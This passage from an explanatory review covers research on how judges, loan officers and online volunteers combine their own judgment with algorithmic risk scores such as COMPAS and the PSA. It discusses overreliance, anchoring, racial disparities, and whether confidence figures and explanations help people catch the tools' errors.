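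Lin and colleagues also tested whether more information would help people predict reoffending. For defendants from two other states, the researchers added ten facts about such things as education, employment and drug use, taken from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a widely used risk tool. The extra facts improved the statistical model's ranking of defendants but improved the participants' rankings little. In one state, the half of defendants whom participants without feedback rated riskiest included 58% of those who later went back to prison or jail. A random half would have included 50%. The riskiest half according to the LSI-R included 74%, and the riskiest half according to the researchers' own model included 80%.

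These results are evidence against the idea that people use a detailed file better than a formula does. They are weaker evidence about the value of information that only the person has, because a model could also use every fact the participants saw. The participants were also not judges, although experience as a judge may not help much if judges rarely get feedback on their decisions.

### Why it is hard to score a judge

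Court records show researchers what real judges decided, but not what they predicted. A judge who releases a defendant with a high score may think the risk is low, or may think it is high and still not want to jail a mother of three over a minor charge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem: a decision can look like a bad prediction if it serves goals that the researcher leaves out. The problem is worst in sentencing, where judges also consider deterrence and what the offender deserves.

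Selective labels make the comparison between judge and model uneven, because researchers can check what happened when the judge released someone the model would have detained, but not when the judge detained someone the model would have released. Estimating the missing outcomes from released people with the same record would assume that the judge's private information was worthless, which is the point in dispute.

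### Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions in New York City. They chose bail partly to limit the omitted payoff problem. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges could legally consider only the risk of flight or rearrest.

The researchers first trained a model on the records of released defendants. It combined many small decision trees, each of which corrected errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers then compared the model's predictions with the judges' decisions. Judges were more likely to detain defendants with higher predicted risk, but the release rate levelled off among the riskiest defendants.

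To deal with selective labels, the researchers used the fact that chance largely determined which judge heard a case, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Their caseloads are alike on average, so the researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90 releases, whose outcomes they know, and treat the 10 that the model rates riskiest as detained. They can then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the remaining 80 miss court, using the model's ratings to choose the extra detentions worked better than the strict judge's choices.

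In the real data, stricter judges detained additional defendants from across the range of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest. Even the most lenient judges detained some defendants, so the researchers tested a range of assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved if released.

In their policy simulation, basing releases on the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failure to appear in court, so the 24.7% is mostly a fall in missed court dates. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the model could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

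The judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. The researchers also trained a second model to predict what the judges would decide, not what defendants went on to do. Decisions based on this imitation reduced crime compared with the judges' own decisions. An imitation built from recorded facts keeps a judge's habits but drops whatever varies from case to case, including noise and private information. It could do better than the judges only if the noise hurt their decisions more than the private information helped them.

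The simulation shows what could happen if a purpose-built model made the decisions. It does not estimate what judges would do with the model's advice, and the PSA and COMPAS are much simpler than that model. It also pools judges, which requires assuming, for example, that they all have the same priorities and equally good private information. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, set out to drop such assumptions.

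### Rambachan's test for individual judges

Rambachan tests whether any set of priorities and any private information could explain each judge's decisions. A longer draft, Rambachan (2022), gives the details. It covers New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 and tests the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each.

The method sorts defendants into ten groups by predicted risk of missing court, using a model trained on other judges' cases. It then looks for a judge who releases people from a high-risk group while detaining people from a low-risk group who would have done better. Nobody knows how the detained people would have behaved, but lenient judges' cases put a ceiling on it. Suppose that in some low-risk group the lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 10 of the 90 miss court. Even if all 10 detained defendants would have missed court too, the total could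 not exceed 20 in 100. Now take a stricter judge who releases 70 of every 100 such defendants, of whom eight miss court. At most 12 of her 30 detained defendants would have done so, or 40%. If 45% of the people she releases from a high-risk group miss court, she could have swapped some of them for people she detained, and had fewer missed court dates with the same number in jail. (The figures are invented.)

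Private information cannot explain this pattern, because the ceiling covers everyone she detained in the low-risk group, whatever she knew about them. A preference could explain it, such as being deliberately easier on young defendants, so Rambachan ran the test several times, allowing judges to treat people differently by race, by race and age, or by race and the seriousness of the charge.

After a correction for the number of tests, five to eight of the 25 judges (20% to 32%) failed, depending on which preferences the test allowed. Without the correction, about half failed. The often-quoted "at least 20%" refers to the five judges. It is a lower bound because the test detects only mistakes too large for any assumption about the detained defendants to explain.

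The judges who failed underreacted to risk, treating the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. Their largest errors all concerned defendants with very high or very low predicted risk. A judge who has to approve every case can therefore make mistakes even in the clear ones, although people usually think of review as leaving those to the tool and the rest to human judgment.

### Limits on combining two predictions

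Suppose again that all errors are equally bad. The override arithmetic then implies that a person can improve on a tool only if they can recognise some kind of case in which it is wrong more often than right. The best possible reviewer would choose the more likely outcome in every kind of case they can tell apart, so if the tool already gives that outcome in all of them, the reviewer can only match it. A person doesn't have to predict better than the tool overall, and predicting equally well doesn't guarantee that they can help.

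The Broward County experiment provides an example. Tan and colleagues compared COMPAS with the pooled answers of Dressel and Farid's participants for the same 1,000 defendants:

| | Share of defendants |
|---|---|
| Both right | 49.0% |
| Only COMPAS right | 16.2% |
| Only the participants right | 15.9% |
| Both wrong | 18.9% |

Someone who always knew whether to believe COMPAS or the participants would have been right 81% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained models to find out how much of this gain was achievable. For the 32% of defendants on whom COMPAS and the participants disagreed, the best model had an AUC of only 0.60, compared with 0.56 for the participants' scores alone. Both COMPAS and the participants relied mainly on age and the number of prior offences, and these defendants were much like the others in both respects.

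Combining a judge's opinion with a tool's score adds little when both are based on the same few facts. If the tool already makes the best possible use of the recorded facts, and the judge knows nothing else, her opinion cannot improve the prediction. No real tool uses the facts that well. The PSA, for example, reduces a criminal history to nine factors with rounded weights, so a judge who reads the whole record might improve the prediction even if she knows nothing beyond it.

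### When calibrated confidence is not enough

A reviewer who does have private information still has to combine it with the score. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, proves that even when scores are perfectly calibrated, a rational decision maker may be unable to find the best way to use them alongside her own judgment.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A tool gives 100 applicants a 60% chance of repaying and another 100 an 80% chance, and both figures are exactly right on average. A loan officer has separately noted whether he feels confident or doubtful about each person.

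| Tool's estimate | Officer doubtful | Officer confident |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of repaying | 16 of 20 repay (80%) | 44 of 80 repay (55%) |
| 80% chance of repaying | 24 of 40 repay (60%) | 56 of 60 repay (93%) |

The officer's impressions have some predictive value, since 71% of the people he trusts repay, compared with 67% of those he doubts. If the lender wants to approve anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying, the best policy is to approve the 60 people whom both the tool and the officer favour, plus the 20 whom both rate poorly. Among applicants with the lower score, the officer would have to approve those he doubts and refuse those he trusts.

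A sensible officer would instead follow what the paper calls a monotone policy, in which more confidence, his own or the tool's, never makes approval less likely. The best monotone policy approves only the 60 and rejects 20 people, 16 of whom would have repaid. The proof shows that there are always calibrated scores for which every monotone policy does worse than the best possible policy, but it doesn't show how common such scores are in practice.

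Calibration fails here because it averages over everyone with the same score, and the officer's doubts divide those people into groups with very different outcomes. The problem would disappear if the score were also calibrated separately for the applicants he doubts and the applicants he trusts. To check this, the lender would have to record the officer's opinion of each applicant before he saw the score, then wait to see which loans were repaid.

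### Passing selected cases to a person

Another approach, which computer scientists call *learning to defer*, is to let the tool decide most cases and send a person only those the person is likely to judge better. The developer trains a model on past cases that include both the person's answers and the true outcomes. For each new case, the model then estimates the outcome and whether the person would predict it better.

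Suppose a lender's tool is right 85% of the time for applicants with long credit histories, who make up 70% of the total, and 60% of the time for those with short ones. A loan officer is right 70% of the time for both groups. The tool alone is right in 77.5% of cases, so it is more accurate overall than the officer. But if the officer decides on applicants with short histories and the tool decides on the rest, together they are right in 80.5% of cases.

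A cruder rule is to send a person the cases closest to the cut-off, where the tool's predictions are least certain. This works only if the person judges those cases more accurately than the tool does. For the disputed Broward County defendants, the participants and COMPAS were each right about half the time.

Rambachan simulated replacing the New York judges who failed the test with an algorithm, but only for defendants with very high or very low predicted risk. This did at least as well as the judges' own decisions under every weighting of missed court dates against detention, and up to 20% better. For the comparison, Rambachan made the worst-case assumption the data allow about how detained defendants would have behaved. When the algorithm made all of these judges' decisions, the result depended on the weighting and was up to 25% worse under some weightings. The judges may therefore have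 been adding something for defendants with mid-range predicted risk, although the worst-case assumption could also explain part of the difference.

Selective labels also limit what a deferral model can learn. A lender doesn't find out whether the applicants an officer refused would have repaid, so the model could send that officer the kind of applicant he turns down too readily.

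## Do people follow scores too readily in experiments?

Court and loan records show what a person decided after seeing a score, but not what they would have decided without it. Experiments can show both, because researchers either ask people for an answer before and after they see a score or show the score to only some of them. In most experiments, volunteers recruited online read short descriptions of real defendants or borrowers whose outcomes the researchers already know.

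### How researchers measure reliance

Suppose a loan officer predicts whether each of 100 borrowers will repay, then sees a tool's prediction and may change his answer. With invented figures, the results could be:

| Before the officer sees the tool's prediction | Cases | Final answer matches the tool's |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 |
| Officer right, tool wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Officer wrong, tool right | 20 | 8 |
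| Both wrong | 20 | 20 |

*Agreement* is the share of the officer's final answers that match the tool's, here 82%. It overstates his deference, because he agreed with the tool in 70 cases before he knew what it predicted. *Switching* is the share of answers he changed after the advice, here 12%. It is a better measure of the tool's influence, but it doesn't show whether he was right to change his mind.

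To tell whether people follow scores too readily, researchers need to measure overreliance and underreliance separately. In the 10 cases where the officer's initial judgment was right and the tool was wrong, he followed the tool four times, an overreliance rate of 40%. In the 20 cases where the tool was right and his initial judgment was wrong, he kept his own judgment 12 times, an underreliance rate of 60%. He followed the tool too often in some cases and too rarely in others, which a single measure of trust would not reveal.

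Researchers don't agree on how to count overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and finds that about ten treat any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, whatever the person first thought. By that definition, the officer overrelied in 24 of the 30 cases where the tool was wrong (80%), although he had already made 20 of those 24 mistakes on his own. Another ten experiments take the person's first answer into account.

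When people estimate risk as a percentage, the usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (tool's estimate − initial estimate)

If the officer puts the car-loan applicant's risk at 9%, sees the tool's 17% and moves to 13%, the weight is 4 / 8 = 0.5. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the tool and 1 for someone who copies it. Researchers often drop cases where the initial estimate is within five points of the tool's, because dividing by a tiny difference gives extreme values. If people answer only once, researchers can use the average answer of a group that never saw the score in place of the initial estimate.

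### Few yes-or-no answers change

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, tested 103 Americans, most of whom said they had served on a jury. Each participant read descriptions of 50 of the Broward County defendants from Dressel and Farid's experiment and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Participants then saw a tool's prediction and answered again. The tool was a logistic regression that the researchers had built from ProPublica's data. Participants knew that it was right 68% of the time.

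Participants changed 390 of 5,150 answers (7.6%), 340 of them towards the tool. They already agreed with the tool on 71.7% of answers before seeing its advice, and on 77.3% afterwards. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 70 right answers, so roughly three in five changes must have corrected a wrong answer, and the rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that advice had more effect when it favoured the defendant, because twice as many changes went towards "will not reoffend" as towards "will reoffend". Their counts also allow a different reading, because many more answers could change in the defendant's favour. Participants had started out harsher than the tool in 1,149 answers and more lenient in only 309. After the advice, the number of harsher answers fell by 18% and the number of more lenient answers by 26%, so participants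 who disagreed with the tool were, if anything, readier to give way when it predicted reoffending.

In follow-up experiments, participants were no more willing to follow the tool when they learnt the outcome after every case, or when they gained £0.20 for each right answer and lost £0.20 for each wrong one. They were more willing when they were paid to agree with it. In that condition they received £0.10 for every answer that matched the tool's, and gained or lost money for departing from it depending on whether they or the tool was right. They changed about 14% to 16% of their answers. Each condition had only 20 people, so the experiments could have missed modest effects of feedback or pay for accuracy. A loan officer whose manager questions every override has a similar incentive to agree.

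### Risk estimates move further

Changing the scores had a stronger effect. In a pair of experiments, online workers rated the risk of 40 Broward County defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend. In the first experiment, with 225 workers, 54.2% of predictions were right without COMPAS scores and 51.0% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a written warning about possible racial bias, modelled on the one the Wisconsin Supreme Court required in *Loomis*, made no clear difference either.

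In the other experiment, one group saw each COMPAS score lowered by three points and another saw it raised by three, within the limits of the scale. Workers who saw the lowered scores rated the defendants 3.88 on average, and those who saw the raised scores rated the same defendants 5.96. The two displayed scores for a defendant were at most six points apart, so at least a third of the artificial difference carried over into the workers' own ratings, even though everyone could read the defendant's record. This is *anchoring*, the tendency to start from a given number and adjust too little.

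These results are easier to reconcile when the same people give both kinds of answer. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021), 531 online workers judged 40 people sentenced in Pennsylvania. They estimated each person's chance of rearrest within three years and also answered yes or no to whether the person would be rearrested. About half the workers had to commit to an answer before they saw the tool's estimate. These participants gave the tool's estimate an average weight of 0.37 but changed only 10.2% of their yes-or-no answers. Someone who moves from 20% to 35% after seeing a tool estimate of 60% has given it a weight of 0.375 and can still answer "no".

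The participants also converted percentages into answers inconsistently. In 26% of the cases where they put the risk below 50%, they still predicted rearrest. Another reason accuracy is a poor guide to influence is that people who move part of the way towards a tool that is only slightly more accurate don't improve many of their answers, even if the tool influences them strongly.

Fogliato and colleagues also report that they found no anchoring, but they tested whether people stay closer to the tool's estimate when they see it at the outset than when they have to answer first. Final estimates were actually further from the tool's when people saw it immediately, by 16.1 points on average, compared with 13.3 points when they had answered first. One possible reason is that asking someone the same question twice, with only a score added in between, hints that they ought to revise their answer.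 The experiment with altered COMPAS scores tested a different question, whether a higher score produces higher estimates than a lower one, and nothing in the Pennsylvania experiment suggests that it doesn't.

### Better with the tool, but worse than the tool

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied whether this influence improves people's predictions. They asked 554 online workers to estimate the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Each worker judged 25 defendants, and some also saw the estimate of a tool about as accurate as the PSA or COMPAS. Green and Chen scored each answer as 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested and 0 if not, so a perfect prediction scores 1.

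People without the tool averaged 0.756, people with it 0.786, and the tool alone 0.807. Seeing the tool's estimates closed just under 60% of the gap between unaided people and the tool. The average weight of advice was 0.61, so participants gave the tool more weight than their own judgment, but they would have scored better by giving it even more. Only 24% beat the tool over their 25 cases. Participants who were more confident in their predictions tended to do slightly worse.

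Later the same year, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested different ways of presenting the tool, with 1,156 people judging defendants and 732 judging borrowers from the online lender Lending Club. Everyone estimated the risk in 40 cases. The average scores were:

| Condition | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.750 | 0.757 |
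| Tool's estimate shown | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own estimate first, then the tool's | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Tool's estimate shown, outcome revealed after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People did best when they gave their own estimate before seeing the tool's. Part of the benefit came from practice, since even these first estimates were better than those of people who never saw the tool's. Two other designs, which filled in the tool's estimate as the default answer or listed the factors behind it, worked about as well as simply showing the number. Revealing outcomes made estimates worse. After seeing whether the first person had defaulted, many participants began to answer 0% or 100%, as if a 30% estimate were wrong whenever the person did not default.

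Participants could have scored about as well by giving everyone the same estimate. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.750, exactly what people without the tool achieved for defendants. About 32% of these defendants missed court or were arrested, and 26% of the borrowers defaulted. Answering 30% for everyone would have scored about 0.78 for defendants and 0.81 for borrowers, roughly what people achieved with the tool. Much of the tool's benefit may therefore have come from giving people a sense of how common the outcome was, rather than from helping them tell one person's risk from another's. Lin and colleagues' participants also misjudged how common an outcome was, greatly overestimating violent arrests until they received feedback.

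Green and Chen also tested trust calibration, meaning whether people gave the tool more weight in cases where its estimate proved more accurate. They tested five ways of presenting the tool in both settings, which gives ten comparisons. People relied on the tool more when it was more accurate in only one comparison, the loan condition that listed the factors. They relied on it less when it was more accurate in three, and there was no clear relation in the other six. The test is demanding, because even a perfectly calibrated 20% estimate will look bad in the one case in five where the event happens, and nobody can foresee which case that will be. But when people were asked how accurate the tool had been over all 40 cases, their ratings did not rise with its actual accuracy in any condition.

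Judged by accuracy alone, these volunteers followed the tool too little. The experiments gave them few good reasons to depart from it, because they had almost no information that the model lacked. The loan profiles contained only facts that the model had already used, and the defendant profiles added only race and gender.

### Responses to Black and white defendants

In their first experiment, Green and Chen found that people responded to the tool differently depending on the defendant's race. When its estimate was higher than the average estimate of people who hadn't seen it, participants gave it a weight of 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. The published difference of 25.9% is the relative difference between these weights. In absolute terms, the tool raised estimates by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a gap of about one point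 that was not statistically significant when the researchers compared defendants' averages. When the tool's estimate was lower, participants gave it about the same weight for both groups.

Participants also went above the tool's estimate in 30% of judgments about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Race did not explain these departures once the researchers allowed for other facts about the defendant. People raised their estimates for defendants with more arrests and convictions, which the tool had already counted, and Black defendants had more of both on average. A judge who thinks a defendant's record makes the risk higher than the score may likewise be counting that record twice.

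The pattern was stronger in the second experiment. When the tool's estimate was higher than the unaided estimate and people simply saw it, they gave it a weight of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. When people answered first, before seeing the tool's estimate, the difference shrank to 0.07. This comparison favours answering first, because Green and Chen measured movement from each person's own estimate in that condition but from the average of a separate group in the others. But the racial difference in people's average departure from the tool's estimate was also smaller when they answered first, at 0.6 percentage points compared with 2.3 when they simply saw it.

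Fogliato and colleagues looked for the same racial difference in Pennsylvania and did not find it. Their tool used race as an input, because versions without it overestimated the risk for white offenders relative to Black offenders, and it scored people who had already been sentenced. Either difference from the first experiment could explain why the results differed. The evidence that people respond unequally to scores is therefore mixed, and the effect in the first experiment moved estimates by about one point.

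### Estimating risk and deciding what to do about it

A score could help a judge estimate risk more accurately and still make her decisions worse, if it also led her to give risk too much weight relative to a defendant's liberty. Green and Chen (2021) set out to separate these effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. They assigned 1,040 online workers to bail cases and 1,100 to applications for government home improvement loans, which are meant to help low-income people. The instructions explained the competing aims in each setting.

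Within each setting, some participants saw a tool's risk estimate and others did not. A quarter of each group estimated risk, and the rest decided whether to detain or release, or to reject or approve. Nobody did both, because being asked to estimate risk could have made people think more about it. The researchers used the average estimate for each case as a stand-in for the risk the deciders perceived. They then tested whether seeing the tool's estimate changed people's decisions at the same perceived risk.

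| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated risk, defendants | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Defendants detained | 44.5% | 42.1% |
| Average estimated risk, loan applicants | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Loan applications rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |

In the loan cases, the tool lowered people's average estimate of risk by 14 points and made their estimates more accurate, yet they rejected about as many applications as before. At a perceived risk of 30%, the fitted chance of rejection was 8.7% without the tool and 18.8% with it. In the bail cases, the tool made decisions more sensitive to risk. It reduced the chance of detention by 6.3 points at a perceived risk of 30% and increased it by 8.7 points at 60%.

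Green and Chen simulated what would have happened if the tool had changed only the estimates and not how people decided. People would have rejected 14.9% of loan applications instead of 23.2%, and the racial gap in detention would have been 5.6 percentage points instead of 7.5. The paper's summary gives these effects as an 8.3% cut in government aid and a 1.9% rise in racial disparity, but both are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, rejections rose by more than half, the number of loans granted fell by about a tenth, and the racial gap grew by a third.

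Both figures should also be read against their baselines. The simulated rejection rate was only one point higher than with no tool, and the observed rise was not statistically significant. People's estimates fell, and aid would have increased if they had acted on the lower estimates as they had on their earlier ones. Most of the "cut" in aid is the loss of that increase. In the bail simulation, the change in how people weighed risk reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the gap between them.

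Green and Chen interpret this as a change in how people weigh risk against other aims. If so, a tool can change how heavily decision-makers weigh a default or a missed court date, even if no legislature or court chose that change. The participants seemed unaware of it, since those who saw the tool expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

The experiment leaves room for other explanations, although the researchers rule out that the tool merely made people more confident in their estimates. People who put a loan applicant's risk at 38% without a tool may have meant little more than "somewhat risky". Seeing the tool could have taught them what percentages are normal for loans without changing which applicants they considered too risky. The rejection rate would then stay the same while the average estimate fell, as it did. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*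 lends this some support, since its participants were very inconsistent in turning percentages into yes-or-no answers. In the bail cases, the tool may also have brought people's perceptions of risk closer together. The average estimate would then predict each person's decision better, and decisions would look more sensitive to risk even if nobody weighed it differently. Asking the same people for both estimates and decisions could help settle this, but it would also draw their attention to risk.

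### What online volunteers can show about judges and loan officers

Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Researchers usually substitute money for the pressures of a real job. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) examined how they use it in 97 studies of crowd workers making decisions with AI. Only 47 of the studies described both a base payment and a bonus, and researchers seldom explained how they chose the amounts. Kaur and colleagues warn that payment can become the participants' main motive, in place of the stakes the task is supposed to represent.

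Participants in the experiments above often had little or no financial incentive to be accurate. In *Disparate Interactions*, workers could earn a bonus of up to $2, but someone who copied the tool throughout would have earned only about ten cents more than the average person who never saw it. In the 2021 experiment, only those who estimated risk could earn a bonus, while those who decided whether to detain a defendant or refuse a loan received a flat $3. Higher pay might not have changed much, since much larger rewards for accuracy had no visible effect in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, though the groups were small.

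Volunteers also put in little effort. Half of the assessments in the Pennsylvania experiment took about ten seconds or less, even after attention checks had removed some 900 of the 1,438 people who started. Quick answers could mean that volunteers rely on a score more than a careful judge would, or that they barely read it, so the size of the effects is a poor guide to what happens in court.

The larger difference is that judges have to decide on a sentence rather than predict rearrest. Fogliato and colleagues compared their volunteers' predictions with the sentences that Pennsylvania judges had imposed. Among people convicted of drug offences, judges incarcerated 68% of those charged with felonies and 21% of those charged with misdemeanors, although the two groups were later rearrested at similar rates (47% and 45%). Most of that gap in incarceration reflects the seriousness of the offence,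 which the volunteers had no reason to consider when predicting rearrest. Measuring how much a score changes such predictions therefore doesn't show how much it would change a sentence.

Professional experience doesn't necessarily protect people from these effects. Green and Chen cite studies in which judges had many of the same biases as laypeople, and others in which finance professionals were even more averse to losses than laypeople. They also describe an experiment with 340 judges, in which seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a wealthier one. This is better evidence about judges than any result from online workers, although the cases were hypothetical. Like most earlier experiments, it could not show whether the score changed the judges' estimates of risk or the importance they gave to risk.

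## Do confidence figures, explanations and forced pauses help people catch errors?

Most volunteers in these experiments had to work out for themselves when to believe the tool, and few did it well. Designers have tried to help by putting more information on the screen or by changing the order and pace of the work. The EU's AI Act expects high-risk tools to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. A design that makes people suspicious of every score will reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, so reducing overreliance alone does not make a design successful.

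### Three kinds of miscalibration

Suppose a lender's model predicts with 90% confidence that an applicant will repay, but only 70% of such predictions are correct. The model's stated confidence is miscalibrated, and the developers can correct it without involving the loan officer.

The officer can also be miscalibrated about his own accuracy. If he feels 90% sure of judgments that are right 60% of the time, his *self-confidence* is too high, and he will tend to keep his own answer when he should accept the tool's. His *trust in the model* is a separate belief about how often the tool is right. After seeing two bad predictions in one morning, he might think the tool is right half the time when it is actually right 75% of the time.

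A tool and the officer using it can each be overconfident, and correcting one does not correct the other. Even if the tool's 70% confidence figure is accurate, an officer who is wrongly 90% sure of the opposite answer will see no reason to change his mind. An officer who knows his own limits will still go wrong if he takes an overconfident tool's 90% at face value.

A confidence figure is the probability that a yes-or-no prediction is right. If a tool puts the risk of default at 17%, it predicts that the applicant will repay, with 83% confidence. The confidence figure therefore gives new information only to people who haven't been shown the probability, such as those who see only the label "high risk".

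### Confidence figures on the income task

Much of the later work builds on two experiments with the census income data. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether each of 40 people earned more than $50,000. Each profile listed eight facts, such as age, occupation and marital status, and showed how many out of ten people with each characteristic earned more than $50,000. Workers received $3, gained 5 cents for every right answer and lost 2 cents for every wrong one. They practised on 20 cases with feedback. In the main task, they always made their own prediction before seeing anything from the tool.

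The researchers varied three features, which gave eight conditions with nine people in each:

- Half the workers saw a confidence figure, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model is right about similar people.
- Half saw the tool's prediction, while the rest had to decide whether to hand the case over without seeing it.
- Half worked with a tool that ignored marital status, and knew that they had this extra fact.

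To get enough doubtful cases, the researchers drew equal numbers from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%. This lowered the tool's accuracy to 75%, from about 84% on an ordinary sample. The workers' own predictions were right 65% of the time.

Without a confidence figure, people adopted the tool's answer about equally often whatever its confidence level. With the figure, they adopted it more often overall, and nearly all of the increase came when its confidence was above 80%. Below 60%, they seemed to rely on it slightly less than people who saw no figure. Trust calibration clearly improved, and it also improved among people who had to delegate cases to the tool without seeing its answer.

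Showing people a confidence figure did not make their final answers more accurate. The researchers had expected people who saw the figure to beat the tool in cases where it was unsure, but they did not.

### Why better-placed trust did not help

Zhang and colleagues blame overlapping errors, since the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. When a person and a tool disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Let *a* be the share of cases where both are right, *b* the share where only the tool is right, and *c* the share where only the person is right. Then:

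tool's accuracy − person's accuracy = (*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *c*) = *b* − *c*

Wherever the tool is more accurate than the person, it is also right in most of their disagreements. In this experiment, the tool was more accurate in every band of confidence, including the lowest. A worker who used only the confidence figure to decide when to switch to the tool's answer therefore could not expect to do better than one who always switched.

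Relying more on the tool when its confidence was high improved workers' accuracy very little, because they rarely disagreed with it in those cases. If the tool is right in 95% of its most confident cases and a worker in 85%, they disagree in at most 20% of them, or fewer than two of the eight that each worker saw. Even if workers switched to the tool's answer much more often, only about one answer in 40 would change. With 36 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size.

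Knowing a person's marital status, which the model did not, made no difference to how often people switched. This is a weak test of private information, though, because leaving out marital status lowered the model's accuracy by only about one percentage point. Other private information can be far more informative, such as a letter that halves an applicant's estimated risk.

Confidence figures sometimes reduce people's reliance on a tool. In *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), 94 people judged 20 income cases with a tool that was right 75% of the time. The 50 people who saw the tool's confidence had less overreliance than the 44 who did not, but more underreliance, and their accuracy was about the same. The figure seems to have worked mainly by reminding people that the tool could be wrong, so they relied on it less whether it was right or wrong. A confidence figure takes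 only a second or two to read.

### Explanations

In their other experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence figure with a chart explaining each prediction. Each of the eight facts had a bar, orange if the fact pointed towards a high income and blue if it pointed towards a low one, with longer bars for stronger effects. The researchers hoped people would be able to tell when a prediction was uncertain, because no fact would stand out.

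People who saw the chart adopted the tool's answer equally often at every level of confidence, as did people who saw only the prediction. The chart group was no more accurate and, if anything, slightly less. The experiment compared only nine new people with two groups of nine from the earlier one, so it can rule out a large benefit but not a modest one. The chart did indicate how sure the model was, but readers would have had to add up the lengths of the orange bars and the blue bars and find the difference.

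Other experiments have found that explanations improve accuracy, sometimes without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues re-examined a study by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot deception. The tool was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Explanations made people more willing to accept the tool's answers, whether right or wrong, and this raised accuracy because the tool was so much better than its users. The same explanations could do harm with a weaker tool.

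It also matters whether an explanation lets the reader check the answer. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments on *partial* explanations, which leave some of the reasoning for the reader to complete. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. In both tasks, though, a reader who follows the reasoning can see whether the answer is right, which nobody can do for a prediction that a defendant will miss court. An explanation of a risk score can show that the record contains an error or that the model has left something out, but a reviewer who finds neither has learnt little about whether this defendant will turn up.

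### Correcting people's self-confidence

Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured how strongly self-confidence affects reliance on AI. They asked 121 people in the UK to predict from short company summaries whether a share price would rise or fall. Each person then saw an AI's prediction and its stated accuracy, either 51% or 80%. The table shows how often people accepted the AI's answer when it differed from their own.

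| | AI described as 51% accurate | AI described as 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Person's self-confidence high | 16% | 30% |
| Person's self-confidence low | 40% | 45% |

People who were unsure of themselves deferred to a tool barely more accurate than chance almost as often as they deferred to a good one. Overall, self-confidence affected how often people deferred more than the tool's stated accuracy did.

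Takayanagi and colleagues say that shaping self-confidence could improve performance by nearly 50%, but their study did not try to change any participant's confidence. The estimate compares decisions that people happened to make with high or low confidence, and it assumes that a designer could set confidence at will. Achieving the gain would also require raising people's confidence when the AI is wrong and lowering it when the AI is right, and a designer who knew which cases were which could correct the AI's errors without involving a person.

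Ma and colleagues did try to change self-confidence. They first tested three methods on 241 people who made income predictions without any AI:

- *Think the Opposite* made people write down which facts pointed the other way, and why their answer might be wrong.
- *Thinking in Bets* let people stake up to ten coins, worth half a cent each, on every answer.
- *Calibration Status Feedback* put people through 20 extra cases with the right answers, and then showed them a chart of how sure they had been and how often they had been right.

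All three methods made people more accurate than a control group, but only two, writing down objections and getting feedback, brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. People found writing down objections the most demanding of the three. The control group had the worst-calibrated confidence, yet rated its confidence as more appropriate than those two groups rated theirs, so asking reviewers whether they know their limits is unlikely to reveal much.

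The researchers then gave the feedback session to 57 people and compared them with 60 who did not get it. Both groups saw answers from a tool that was right 75% of the time, along with its confidence. People who had received feedback more often chose whichever answer had the higher confidence, their own or the tool's. They underrelied on the tool less than the other group and overrelied on it about as much, and their final answers were more accurate than the tool's.

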